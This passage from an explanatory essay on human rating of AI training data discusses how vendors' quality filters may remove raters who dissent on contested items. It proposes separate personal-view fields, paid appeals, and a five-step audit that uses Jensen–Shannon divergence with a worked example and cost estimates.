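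A second answer costs little because the rater has already read both replies. If it takes 30 seconds at $18 an hour, it adds 15 cents to a $3 task. But none of the studies discussed so far tested this form on paid raters, so it has less evidence than the other methods. Raters may change their own view to match the rule they have just applied, which the client could check by randomizing the order of the questions. They may also suspect that the vendor scores both answers. Because the second answer doesn't affect pay, some people will click it without thinking. A vendor could repeat a few items to check whether raters give the same personal view again, without judging the view itself.

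Reviewers could correct the first field but not the second. The rater should be able to appeal a correction to someone other than the reviewer, and the vendor should always keep the original label. This goes further than Outlier's pilot, which let contributors ask for more context on feedback. Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines*, which advise companies that buy this work, say that raters should know how to contest rejected work. They also say companies should pay for time spent reading instructions and for all completed work except in cases of obvious abuse or fraud. Under that rule, a dissenter would keep the fee for a task even if a reviewer rejected the label.

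The guidelines don't cover time spent on appeals, and few raters will appeal if that time is unpaid. Appeals can also reveal bad rules. If many raters appeal the same correction, the client may find that its rule on direct answers doesn't cover family decisions. But the client still decides what the rule means, so an appeal only protects raters who read it correctly. Objections from raters who want to change the rule appear in the second field.

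### An audit the client can run

A client can audit its current filters to find out whether they remove dissenters, without changing the filters. It has to arrange the audit before the work starts, because a vendor might not keep or share rejected labels.

1. Mark the contested items in advance. People with different moral views should choose them, without seeing any labels. The client also adds attention items, which aren't part of the vendor's own scoring.
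2. Require the vendor to save every label as the rater first submitted it, with an anonymous rater ID, and to record each removal or change and the filter responsible.
3. For each contested item, compare the distribution of answers before and after each filter. Do the same after removing an equal number of raters at random, to see how large a shift chance could produce.
4. Count how many of the removed raters had passed the attention items.
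5. Among raters who passed, compare the removal rates of those who usually chose the client's preferred answer on contested items and those who usually didn't.

One suitable measure for step 3 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) uses to compare a model's answers with people's on items where people disagree. For distributions P and Q with average M, it is

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

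The measure is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. In the care-home example, votes start at 70 percent for B and 30 percent for A. Suppose that all 100 raters show the same pattern across the contested items, and that the attention items catch all 20 random clickers.

| | Remove everyone who misses the gold answer | Remove everyone who fails the attention items |
|---|---|---|
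| Raters removed | 30 | 20 |
| Final split, B to A | 100 to 0 | 75 to 25 |
| Divergence from the original votes | 0.169 | 0.002 |
| Removed raters who had passed the attention items | 20 of 30 | 0 of 20 |
| Attentive raters removed, among those choosing A | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Attentive raters removed, among those choosing B | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The last two rows are the most informative. Removing random clickers also shifts the votes a little, so a shift alone doesn't prove that a filter is unfair. But if a filter removes a much larger share of the attentive raters who choose A than of those who choose B, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Five of the 20 in this example had misread the rulebook, and separate fields would identify them.

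Real filters have smaller effects, so an audit needs many labels. In Pandita and colleagues' simulations with DICES-350, with 100 raters per item, it took at least 1,000 labels to detect random changes to 30 percent of a model's responses and 2,500 to detect changes to 20 percent. At $3 a label, the larger audit would cost $7,500. Filters that all push judgments in one direction might be easier to detect than random changes, but the client is unlikely to learn much from a few dozen labels.

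The audit also misses applicants who were screened out and opinions that raters withheld. To study the screened-out applicants, the vendor could admit a small random sample of those who failed the screening test but passed the attention items, and leave their labels out of the training data. To test whether pay and timers affect answers, it could give a random group of raters a flat rate, no time limit and a promise that nobody will score their answers to contested items. If that group chooses A more often than the other raters do, some of the others are probably hiding their views.
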